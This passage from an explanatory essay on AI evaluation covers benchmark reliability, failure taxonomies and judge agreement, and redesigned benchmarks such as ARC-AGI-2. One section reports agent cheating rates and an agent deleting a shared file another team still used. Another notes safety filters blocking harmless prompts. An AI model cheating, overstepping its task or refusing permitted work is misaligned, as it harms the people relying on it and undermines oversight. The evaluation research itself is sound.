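| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
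| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |

Across the top 12 models, the actual figure is only 1.9 to 7.8 points above the second prediction. The gap would be larger if the models lacked whole skills, because their failures would cluster in certain families. In most families with any failure, a model fails just one of the four prompts, so failing one prompt is a surprisingly weak predictor of failing another, even though both test the same sub-ability.

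However, different models tend to fail the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three prompts together had only 11 failures. That prompt is hard for a reason more specific than "spatial reasoning", which could be a fault in the prompt that the reviewers missed.

### Inability or inconsistency

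The paper argues that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability, since family pass@4 is at least 99.3% for the top 12. But that measure requires only one success in 16 attempts spread over four prompts, so a model that always solved the seed and never solved any of its variants would still score 100%.

The researchers' own breakdown suggests a more mixed explanation. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are nearly all on prompts it got wrong every time. Its accuracy is 97.8% on one attempt and its pass@4 is 97.9%, so extra attempts hardly help. About 11 of the 544 prompts account for almost all its errors, few enough to read one by one.

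Family pass^4 spreads the models out more than ordinary accuracy does. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in ordinary accuracy but 29.4 points behind in family pass^4. Much of the wider gap arises because small error rates compound over 16 attempts, and the order of the models hardly changes. The uncertainty also grows, with the 95% margin for GPT-6.2 Astra rising from 1.5 points to 4.3. The gaps grow somewhat faster than the margins, which makes family pass^4 useful once scores plateau. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 5.5-point lead over GPT-6.2 Sol in family pass^4 is still smaller than the combined margin of about 6.7 points.

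Refusals also count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5's safety filters blocked 1.6% of its answers to these harmless prompts, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Blocked answers are a problem for users, but they aren't evidence of whether the model can count or sort.

It isn't clear how people would do on the same measure, because nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated attempts. On the 136 final seeds, a single person's answer was right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the leading models' accuracy on the full set. If mistakes were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time, though people's mistakes probably aren't independent. The results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models at these tasks.

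### Errors in reading images

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the cause of one wrong answer for each combination of model and prompt. It attributed 73% of these answers to visual perception. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labeling and chose the same cause for 84% of the combinations.

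This figure partly reflects the choice of prompts, since 58% of them include an image. Even so, the error rate must be at least nearly twice as high on prompts with images as on text prompts. The figure also pools all 18 models. The two weakest produced a third of the wrong answers and the top five only 9%, so it mostly describes lower-ranked models. The next table gives family pass^4 by category for four of the models.

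| Model | Maths and algorithms (40 families) | Reasoning and language (18) | Spatial and positional (27) | Vision (51) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 83.3% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3% | 83.7% | 62.4% | 47.9% |

Unlike the other three models, GPT-6.2 Astra has no particular weakness in vision compared with its other categories, apart from maths. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are less than a point apart in ordinary accuracy, at 93.4% and 92.5%, but Hydrogen is 10 points ahead in maths and 14.5 points behind in vision. The confidence intervals overlap in both categories, so these differences would need checking on more prompts.

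Extra reasoning time helps much less with images than with symbols. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in maths and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Presumably a model that misreads an image gains little from reasoning longer about the misreading. In 16% of the failed combinations, the error involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped another, such as keys bunched on a ring, a description specific enough to guide new test items.

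The two studies' agreement on counting is more persuasive than either result alone because different people wrote the questions and most of the models were different. However, both teams kept questions partly because models had failed them, and both used a Gemini model as the grader. An audit of Humanity's First Exam found that only 3% of the answers marked wrong might be defensible, but it didn't look for wrong answers that the grader had marked correct.

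### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Simple prompts reveal little about how a model handles long assignments, where it has to find information, use tools and decide what matters. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a set of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch AI judges the models' work by the standards it applies to human work. The researchers point out that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them.

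In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led these tests, with an average of 65%. They were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives their overall scores as 164 and 166, respectively. Even existing benchmarks could show differences by subject that these overall scores hide. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the index's mathematics scale but scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

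The next versions scored about the same on the index but differed widely on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports hand-graded results for six models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

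Hong also reports that, in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with this bias would be poor at checking its own drafts, and a benchmark of questions with known answers is unlikely to reveal the bias.

All these tasks come from one research group, whose staff also set the standard. Another employer might value different things in a chart or a research plan and rank the two models differently. The 17-point gap is therefore good evidence about work at Epoch AI, but for other employers it is only a reason to run similar tests. Humanity's First Exam ranks the same two models in the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra 19 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on family pass^4. The two results are compatible because reading a crowded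 image correctly 16 times and planning a good study are different skills.

### How often agents cheat

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 private scenarios. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although their accuracy on Humanity's First Exam differs by only half a point. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2, which did better at Epoch AI's work, cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free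 up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. With 25 scenarios, the difference between the two GPT models means little, but the difference between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance.

### What these samples can support

These results are a strong reason not to treat two models as interchangeable just because their aggregate scores are close. This holds even if some of the gaps aren't real, because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each beat the other on one of two tests, by 17 and 19 points, and cheating rates vary widely among models that are all good at answering questions.

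Choosing a model for one particular skill takes much more data. If two models' true accuracies on a sub-task are 60% and 70%, an evaluator needs about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 95% confidence level, or somewhat fewer when comparing the models question by question. The largest sub-task in Blind-Spots-Bench has 53 questions. The largest in Humanity's First Exam has 68 prompts, but they belong to only 17 families, so they provide less information than 68 unrelated prompts would. With samples of this size, an evaluator can tell that a model is far worse at counting objects than at arithmetic, but usually can't tell which of two good models counts better.

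Like the error rates from a search, these scores don't measure how often users run into such failures. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of about 2% applies to prompts that at least one earlier model had already failed.

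## Sorting failures into categories, and testing the categories

An evaluator can see from a low score on counting where a model fails, but not how it fails or what to test next. Evaluators therefore often sort failures into named categories, called a failure taxonomy, and count how many fall into each. For example, if 30% of a model's failures came from ignoring part of the instructions, the next benchmark might include more items with detailed instructions. But this only works if different people would sort the failures in roughly the same way.

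### One failure sorted three ways

Suppose a photograph shows 14 eggs in a bowl, one of them partly hidden behind the others. An evaluator asks how many eggs there are, and a model answers 13.

The evaluator could sort this failure by what the task demands, in this case "counting objects in an image". Santelmo and colleagues and Kelly and colleagues organised their benchmarks this way. The label depends only on the question, so it also applies to items the model got right, which lets the evaluator calculate the model's accuracy for the category.

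Another option is to sort by how the response goes wrong, for example "missed a partly hidden object". This comes closer to explaining the failure, but it takes some guesswork, because the model may have missed the hidden egg, skipped a visible one, or counted correctly and then written the wrong number. Such near misses are common. In Kelly and colleagues' results, 173 of 303 counting errors were off by one or had a single wrong element.

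The evaluator could also group items that the same models fail, as Saban did. For example, the models that miscount the eggs might also fail to read a sign behind a lamp post and to follow one cable through a tangle. These three items would form a group, although only one involves counting. The group has no obvious name. Each item may involve a partly hidden object, but the items could also be linked in other ways. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* lists three reasons why models err on the same items: they learned from similar text, the items have something in common, or the answer key is wrong.

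Each way of sorting suggests a different next test.

| Sorted by | Label | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| What the task demands | Counting objects in an image | Pictures of many kinds of object, in small and large numbers |
| How the response goes wrong | Missed a partly hidden object | The same 14 eggs, once spread out and once piled up |
| Which models fail together | Grouped with the sign and the cable | Pictures in which one thing covers another, with nothing to count |

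If a model counts eggs correctly when they are spread out but not when they are piled up, the overlap is probably the problem. If it also can't read partly covered signs, the weakness is wider than counting. A new benchmark based only on the label "counting" might miss this, because the model could do well on pictures where nothing overlaps.

### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by how the response goes wrong. It argues that a question's topic doesn't reveal why a model failed. A model could get a differential equations question wrong by misreading it, miscalculating or applying the wrong rule.

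The ErrorMap method starts by labeling individual failures. A language model, gpt-oss-120b in the experiments, reads a wrong response together with the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct responses from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs and checks the wrong response against each requirement. It then identifies the first major error and gives it a short label. In one example, the question asks for all positive whole numbers a, b and c that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found the numbers 10, 10 and 1, but its final answer gave only one of the three possible orders. ErrorMap labeled this error "Incomplete solution set".

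Next, the language model reads these labels in batches of 500. It proposes up to 25 categories from the first batch, revises them as it reads more, and then assigns each label to one category. It can repeat the process within each category to create subcategories.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues produced the ErrorAtlas taxonomy by running ErrorMap on results from 83 models and 35 datasets in areas such as medicine, mathematics, coding and function calling (using software tools through structured commands). They sampled about 10% of the failures (roughly 7,000) and obtained 17 categories. The table shows eight of them, with their shares across all the datasets and in three benchmarks that mainly test reasoning and knowledge (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH).

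| Category | All 35 datasets | Three reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misinterpreting the specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | Under 1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |
| Counting or enumeration error | 4.7% | 5% |

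Ashury-Tahan and colleagues highlight the top two categories as common but little studied. Missing elements, where an answer is typically partly right but skips a detail, an instruction or part of the question, turned up in 82 of the 83 models. Earlier work hardly mentioned them outside research on information retrieval.

The ranking depends heavily on the choice of datasets, and it also seems to depend on how the researchers weighted them. The three reasoning benchmarks alone contributed 947 logical reasoning errors. That would be about 13% of 7,000 failures, but the reported figure for all the datasets together is only 9.1%. The overall figures may therefore give each dataset equal weight, and 14 of the 35 datasets come from a single function-calling benchmark. Logical reasoning errors are probably the most common by raw count, and the paper's main list of categories puts them first.

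Some of the missing elements may also reflect strict grading. One question asks what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but the reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc. ErrorMap recorded this as omitting a required list. The asker may well have wanted the full list, but a question that explicitly asked for it would be a fairer test.

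Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the categories mainly with another language model. Given a failure's assigned category and a randomly chosen alternative, this model preferred the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is easy because a random alternative is usually a poor fit, so the result is weak evidence that failures are sorted correctly between similar categories, such as "missing required element" and "incomplete reasoning".

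In a harder test, the researchers reworded the instructions for the first step and compared the labels. They read 100 pairs of labels themselves and found that 25% named different errors. The list of categories was fairly stable with a larger, 15% sample. But with a 5% sample and a smaller model, the new list covered only about half of the original categories.

### Shared failure modes in terminal agents

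Failure categories can also describe long tasks, such as those given to terminal agents, which are AI systems that run commands, write code and read the results through a computer's command line. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) investigated whether small models fail at this work in different ways from a frontier model. They compared two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the frontier model GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters. They used GPT-5 to check a sample of each model's failed runs for each of eight failure modes separately, so one run could show several.

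Three failure modes were among the most frequent for every model:

- repeating a step that the agent had already tried, although nothing relevant had changed
- disobeying an explicit instruction in the task
- checking the result weakly, without covering the properties that matter.

The small models showed all three in a larger share of their failed runs. Another failure mode, carrying on after the agent should have stopped, was about equally common in small and large models.

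These are shares of failed runs, and small models also fail more often. On TBLite, a set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in 42.0%. If weak checking appeared in half of each model's failed runs, it would affect 14% of all GLM-5.2 runs and 29% of all Qwen3.5-9B runs.

The results don't show that the models fail for the same reasons. There are only eight categories, and they are broad enough that two models could both be labeled as repeating steps when one forgot its earlier attempt and the other misread an error message. The models also fail on different tasks. GLM-5.2's failures probably come from harder tasks on average, which could affect how often each failure mode appears.

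Suvarna and colleagues therefore ran further experiments that don't depend on GPT-5's labels. To study checking, they collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task and had each model choose the attempt most likely to have succeeded. The tasks' own tests determined whether the choice was right.

| Who chooses | Chosen attempt succeeded |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% |
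| Tmax-9B | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% |

Even choosing perfectly among the 32 attempts would solve only 85% of tasks, because every attempt failed on the rest. The small models were clearly worse at recognising a successful attempt, and they were also more overconfident. Before starting, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for GLM-5.2.

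This is better evidence of a weakness than the failure counts alone, but judging finished attempts isn't quite the same as checking one's own work along the way. The study covers only one large model and two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and a further-trained version of it, Tmax-9B, so the results may not apply to small models in general.

### Failures that fit several categories

GPT-5 could give a failed run several labels. Many taxonomies allow only one, so the counts can depend on an arbitrary choice. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, ran into this problem while trying to measure "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a required part of a problem but then drops or misuses it. For example, it might state that a worker's hourly pay rises halfway through the week, but then use the first rate for every day.

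Beesetty gave twelve models translated versions of 22 grade-school word problems in 11 languages. The 22 problems were variations on only eight originals. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each response, looking for evidence of three types of failure. A program then gave each failure a single label by testing for the types in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse, the first type tested, was the most common failure in all twelve models.

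Of the 1,546 failures, 775 (50.1%) had evidence of more than one type. Nearly all of these showed both collapse and "reasoning drift", in which the early steps are correct but a later error makes the rest wrong. The two definitions overlap because a model that notices a detail and later drops it has often got its early steps right. When Beesetty tried every possible order of the types, their shares of the failures changed greatly.

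| Label | Share when tested first | Share when tested last |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional collapse | 76.4% | 26.4% |
| Reasoning drift | 64.7% | 14.9% |
| Format instability | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The remaining 8.5% of failures fit none of the three types, so the order doesn't affect them. The range for collapse is 50 points because half of all failures fit both collapse and another type. Putting drift first made it the most common failure in 11 of the 12 models.

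It is equally correct to test for collapse or drift first, but the order could affect the resulting benchmark. Someone who tested for collapse first might write problems with details that are easy to drop, while someone who tested for drift first might write problems with more steps.

ErrorMap has no fixed order of tests, but it also allows only one category per failure, which hides any overlap. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that a single mistake can reflect several problems. For example, a model that says mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome may have a fact wrong or be confusing the roles of two molecules.

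### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Overlapping categories can still be useful if different raters agree on which failures belong in each. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of failures that two raters label the same way, but some of those matches happen by chance. If two people each label a random 90% of failures "careless", they will agree on about 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If P_o is the observed share of agreement and P_e is the share expected by chance, then

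κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

Beesetty had native speakers, one for each language, review 179 of the responses. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude Sonnet 5 on whether the answers were correct (κ = 0.93). Without seeing the judge's verdict, they also decided which of the 142 responses they considered wrong were cases of collapse.

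| | Reviewer: collapse | Reviewer: not collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142 responses, so P_o is 0.507. The judge found collapse in 94 responses (66.2%) and the reviewers in 52 (36.6%). If these decisions were unrelated, both would say "collapse" in 24.2% of cases and both would say "not collapse" in 21.4%, so P_e is 0.457. This gives

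κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09

so the judge and the reviewers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

Kappa can be hard to interpret for rare categories. Suppose two raters examine 100 failures and each puts five into a category, but they have only two of those failures in common. They agree on 94% of the 100 failures, yet κ is only 0.37. With three in common, κ would be 0.58, so a single failure makes a big difference. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports that Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human annotators had a κ of 0.85 for one type of violation but about zero for two others, and attributes the near-zero values largely to how rarely those violations occurred. An evaluator should therefore look at the raw counts as well as κ.

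### Testing the judge's instructions

A low κ between a judge and human reviewers may mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that the judge applies it differently than people do. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker for each language review the same 142 responses. The second reviewers marked 21 of them "unclear". On the other 121, the two sets of reviewers agreed fairly well (κ = 0.66), while neither agreed with the judge (κ below 0.10). People could therefore apply the category consistently in most cases.

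The judge's instructions differed from the reviewers'. Its definition of collapse included details the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' definition covered only those it had noticed. The judge had to look for evidence of every failure type, but the reviewers answered one yes/no question. Only the reviewers saw a worked example, and only the judge was told to check responses against the reference answer.

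Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the reviewers' instructions word for word. Its agreement with the second reviewers rose from κ = 0.15 to 0.64 on the 106 responses for which both gave a definite answer. This was almost as high as the agreement between people. The earlier low agreement therefore came mostly from the instructions rather than the model's abilities, though the experiment can't show which of the four differences mattered most.

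The reviewers and the re-instructed judge all saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow interpretation. Agreement between the two sets of reviewers also falls to κ = 0.47 if all 21 unclear cases are treated as collapse.

Comparing two AI judges would not have revealed the problem. On the same 121 responses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed more with the original judge (κ = 0.33) than with either set of reviewers (κ below 0.10). This fits the finding in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models often make the same mistakes.

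This is relevant to the causes of failure in Humanity's First Exam, where the two AI judges had a κ of 0.81, but Kelly and colleagues only spot-checked the labels and did not have human annotators validate them. The finding that most errors involve visual perception is probably right, since that category is broad and fairly obvious. The finer causes, such as hidden objects, are less certain.

### A missing clause that looked like a reasoning failure

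Beesetty's judge found 1.8 times as many cases of collapse as the first reviewers did. Most of the excess came from two closely related problems, where the judge found 46 cases and the reviewers 11. On the other problems, the judge found 48 and the reviewers 41.

The two problems are about the percentage of puppies that have spots. In one, 702 of the 900 puppies belong to Ibrahim. In the English text, each of his dogs has "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 are spotted. Another 99 puppies have spots, which makes the answer 801/900, or 89%. But the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the words "with spots", so a model that reads either one carefully will count only the other 99 and answer 11%.

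The judge compared this with the reference answer of 89% and usually concluded that the model had noticed Ibrahim's puppies and then dropped them. It labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese responses as collapse, while the two sets of reviewers gave that label to 4 and 8 of them. One reviewer noted that the model hadn't counted Ibrahim's puppies as spotted because the question didn't mention their spots.

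All twelve models scored 0% on these problems in both languages. Such complete failure is a reason to check the item first, as it was with the ImageNet photographs that every classifier got wrong. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had found other faults, but it didn't catch this one because the omitted words didn't include a number.

The faulty translations don't explain all of the disagreement, since κ between the judge and the first reviewers was only 0.18 even without this group of problems. But a designer who relied on the judge's labels might have concluded that models are especially prone to collapse in Bengali, and written more problems to test for it.

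### Checking a taxonomy before using its counts

These results suggest that before using failure counts to design a benchmark, an evaluator should allow several labels per failure and report how often they overlap. If each failure needs a single label, perhaps because it has to go to a particular team, the evaluator should try considering the failure types in different orders and see whether their ranking changes. Beesetty's judge had already recorded evidence for each type separately, so this only took another pass over the existing results.

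At least two people should then label a sample without seeing each other's answers or the AI judge's. Their level of agreement shows whether the category is clear enough to use, and gives a standard to measure the judge against. The sample has to include difficult cases. In Beesetty's early results, from six languages, the judge and the reviewers found collapse almost equally often, but the first reviewers to respond happened to cover the languages in which the models did best.

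Agreement also has to be measured separately for each category. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports very high agreement between two people (κ = 0.91). It also reports that two AI judges agreed on the labels for 71% of 600 responses, but on none of the cases of "confidence snowballing", in which an early error carries through the rest of the reasoning unnoticed.

A clearer rule may help when people disagree about a category. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labelled 536 failures of multi-agent AI systems. They agreed least on the category covering repeated steps and stalled progress (multi-rater κ = 0.37), so the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it. Repetition is hard to define as a failure because retrying is sometimes sensible. This is a reason for some caution about the repeated steps that GPT-5 found in terminal agents.

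*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a taxonomy of agent failures before using it. Two panels of three people labelled 182 failed runs using 18 candidate categories. Overall agreement was reasonable (κ = 0.66), but six categories had a κ below 0.5, so the researchers merged them into "Others". One of the six was for tasks whose tests don't match their instructions, which shows that people disagree about whether a failure is the model's fault.

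Shi and colleagues then adjusted the instructions for an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, over 14 rounds and applied the judge to about 6,000 failed runs. The judge's κ against the human labels was 0.51 overall and above 0.5 for six of its 12 categories. But they tuned and tested the judge on the same 182 runs, so its agreement on new runs is probably lower.

The last check is to trace any consistent disagreement back to individual items, as Beesetty did with the puppies. Splitting the results by language, topic or source can show where the disagreement comes from. Shi and colleagues also found several questions on which all 16 combinations of model and agent software gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key because the key was wrong. Labelling those responses as factual errors would have wrongly suggested that the models shared a gap in their knowledge.

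Even when a category is reliable, its share of failures can be misleading. Suppose a model fails 100 items, 20 of them because of miscounting, and its successor fails 60, again 20 of them because of miscounting. Miscounting has risen from 20% to 33% of failures, although the new model miscounts no more often. To compare models, the evaluator should divide the number of failures in a category by the number of items attempted.

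### How fine the categories should be

A specific category such as "missed a partly hidden object" is more useful for writing new items than a broad one such as "visual error", because the evaluator can see what to put in the picture. But narrower categories contain fewer failures. The model in the earlier 1,000-item example had about 38 real failures, an average of about two for each of ErrorAtlas's 17 categories.

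Splitting failures into finer categories hurts comparisons between models the most. Suppose a category makes up 20% of one model's failures and 10% of another's. An evaluator needs about 200 failures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If the category is split into four equal parts, each comparison is between 5% and 2.5%, which takes about 900 failures per model. Models that are 95% accurate would need to answer 18,000 items instead of 4,000 to produce that many failures.

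People may also find finer categories harder to apply. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement between annotators (κ) was initially only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because some cases were borderline and annotators interpreted the finer failure types differently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that both people and models agreed much less on rare types of translation error than on common ones.

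Allowing several labels per item makes the categories larger. *SkillEval* (2026), which labels benchmark items by the skills they require, raised the average number of items per skill from 95 to 139 this way. The benefit is limited because counting the same item under two skills adds no new evidence and makes the results for those skills harder to separate.

A practical compromise is to record specific labels but combine them into broader categories when reporting rates. The egg failure could be labelled "missed a partly hidden object" and counted under "miscounting". The evaluator should decide how to combine the labels before comparing models, since otherwise it's easy to choose the grouping that produces the largest gap. The specific labels help in deciding what to test next. Three failures involving hidden objects are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a good reason to make 100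 new pictures with overlapping objects and measure the rate on those.

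## How follow-up benchmarks have been built around known weaknesses

Researchers have built several follow-up benchmarks around weaknesses in earlier tests or in the models tested on them. FrontierMath's second version mainly corrected faulty problems, while the successors to VQA, SQuAD, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard changed what a model has to do to score well.

### Two early examples

VQA is a set of questions about photographs, and in 2016 models could answer many of them with little use of the picture. According to *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". VQA v2 made guessing from the question alone less useful by pairing similar photographs that need different answers to the same question. One question asks whether an umbrella is upside down, and the answer is yes for one photograph and no for the other. A model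 that ignores the photographs gives the same answer both times, so it gets at most one of the two right.

A leading model trained on the original VQA data scored about 60% on the original questions and 54% on the balanced ones in VQA v2. Scores on VQA v2 then rose gradually, from about 70% for the winning entry in a 2017 competition to 84% for Google's PaLI model in 2022, so the new version distinguished between models for around five years.

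In the first version of SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, the paragraph always contained the answer, so a model never had to recognise that an answer was missing. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. Some earlier datasets had generated such questions automatically, which made them easy to spot. Rajpurkar and colleagues instead paid people to write questions that looked answerable.

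SQuAD 2.0 is scored with F1, which measures how closely the words of a model's answer match the reference answer. A strong system that scored 86% on the old version scored only 66% on the new one. But SQuAD 2.0 didn't last nearly as long as VQA v2. In September 2019, 15 months after its release, Google's ALBERT model scored 92.2%, above the human score of 89.5%.

### Shortcuts and missing skills

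The original VQA had a shortcut that let models score well without the skill its designers wanted to test. SQuAD's first version didn't test one skill at all, so models that lacked it lost no points. A new version can fix either flaw, but the designer has to check the two fixes differently.

A benchmark designer can check that a shortcut is gone by testing a model that has nothing else to rely on. For VQA v2, this means measuring how well a model answers the questions without seeing the photographs.

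A skill that the earlier benchmark missed needs its own score, because different weaknesses can produce the same overall score. Suppose half the questions in a test are unanswerable and a model scores 66% overall. It may be right on 86% of the answerable questions and 46% of the unanswerable ones, which would mean that it still answers too readily. Or it may be right on 66% of each, because it now also declines to answer some answerable questions.

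### Why ARC-AGI needed a second version

The first ARC-AGI had both faults. François Chollet, an AI researcher, released it in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems it has never seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old tasks shouldn't help.

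However, many of the rules were simple enough to find by brute-force search. A program can combine basic operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until one combination reproduces all the examples. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 possible two-step rules, which a computer can check quickly, but 10 billion five-step rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, notes that most of the original tasks need only one or two steps.

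*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in a 2020 competition on the earlier benchmark solved 20% of the private tasks, while the hundreds of teams together solved 49%. The successful teams mostly used variations of brute-force search. The combined figure overstates what any single program could do, but it suggests that nearly half the benchmark may have rewarded computing power more than reasoning.

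The private tasks were also becoming less useful as a hidden test. Four competitions used the same 100 tasks and gave teams an estimated 10,000 scores on them, and teams could learn a little from each score about what worked. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at $20,000 per task. Akhtar and Reuel's slides describe ARC-AGI-1 as a case of stagnation that a breakthrough could end, and models that reason at length before answering were such a breakthrough.

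### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new benchmark kept the grid format so researchers could reuse their software, but its designers tried to exclude tasks that brute-force search could solve. They also wrote tasks around three weaknesses they had seen when testing models. The table draws on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the technical report.

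| Weakness | What models did | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting symbols | Looked for symmetry and other visual patterns, but didn't give the symbols a meaning | Coloured rectangles with holes form a key, which gives the colour for every shape with the same number of holes |
| Combining rules | Found a single rule reliably, but struggled when several rules interacted | Crop the grid to a frame, resize the objects and fit each one into the hole that matches its shape |
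| Applying a rule according to context | Fixed on surface patterns and missed what decides how the rule applies | Stack shapes on the left or the right, depending on the colour of their outline |

Some tasks also have many steps, each depending on the result of the one before. These tasks are hard to solve by search because the number of possible rules grows quickly.

A task can also be hard because it is ambiguous or its recorded answer is wrong, so the foundation paid 407 members of the public to try candidate tasks. It kept a task for the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it, because two people independently reaching the recorded answer is good evidence that the task makes sense. The designers also compared tasks by eye and removed one of any two that a single program could probably solve. They then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the public and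 private sets differed by no more than one percentage point.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but this figure describes the group as a whole rather than a typical person. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, and Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page lists an average human score of 60%. A task can meet the two-person rule and still be hard for most people. For example, if each of ten people has a 20% chance of solving a task, there is a 62% chance that at least two will solve it.

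### From 3% to 96%

Scores on the new version were very low at first. The table shows five systems in May 2025.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects (2024 competition winner) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium reasoning effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Icecuber (2020 competition winner) | 17.0% | 1.6% |

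These systems are up to 39 points apart on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.1 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, which is two or three tasks out of 120. Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise. For its first few months, ARC-AGI-2 was too hard for all the models, so it was less useful for comparing them than ARC-AGI-1.

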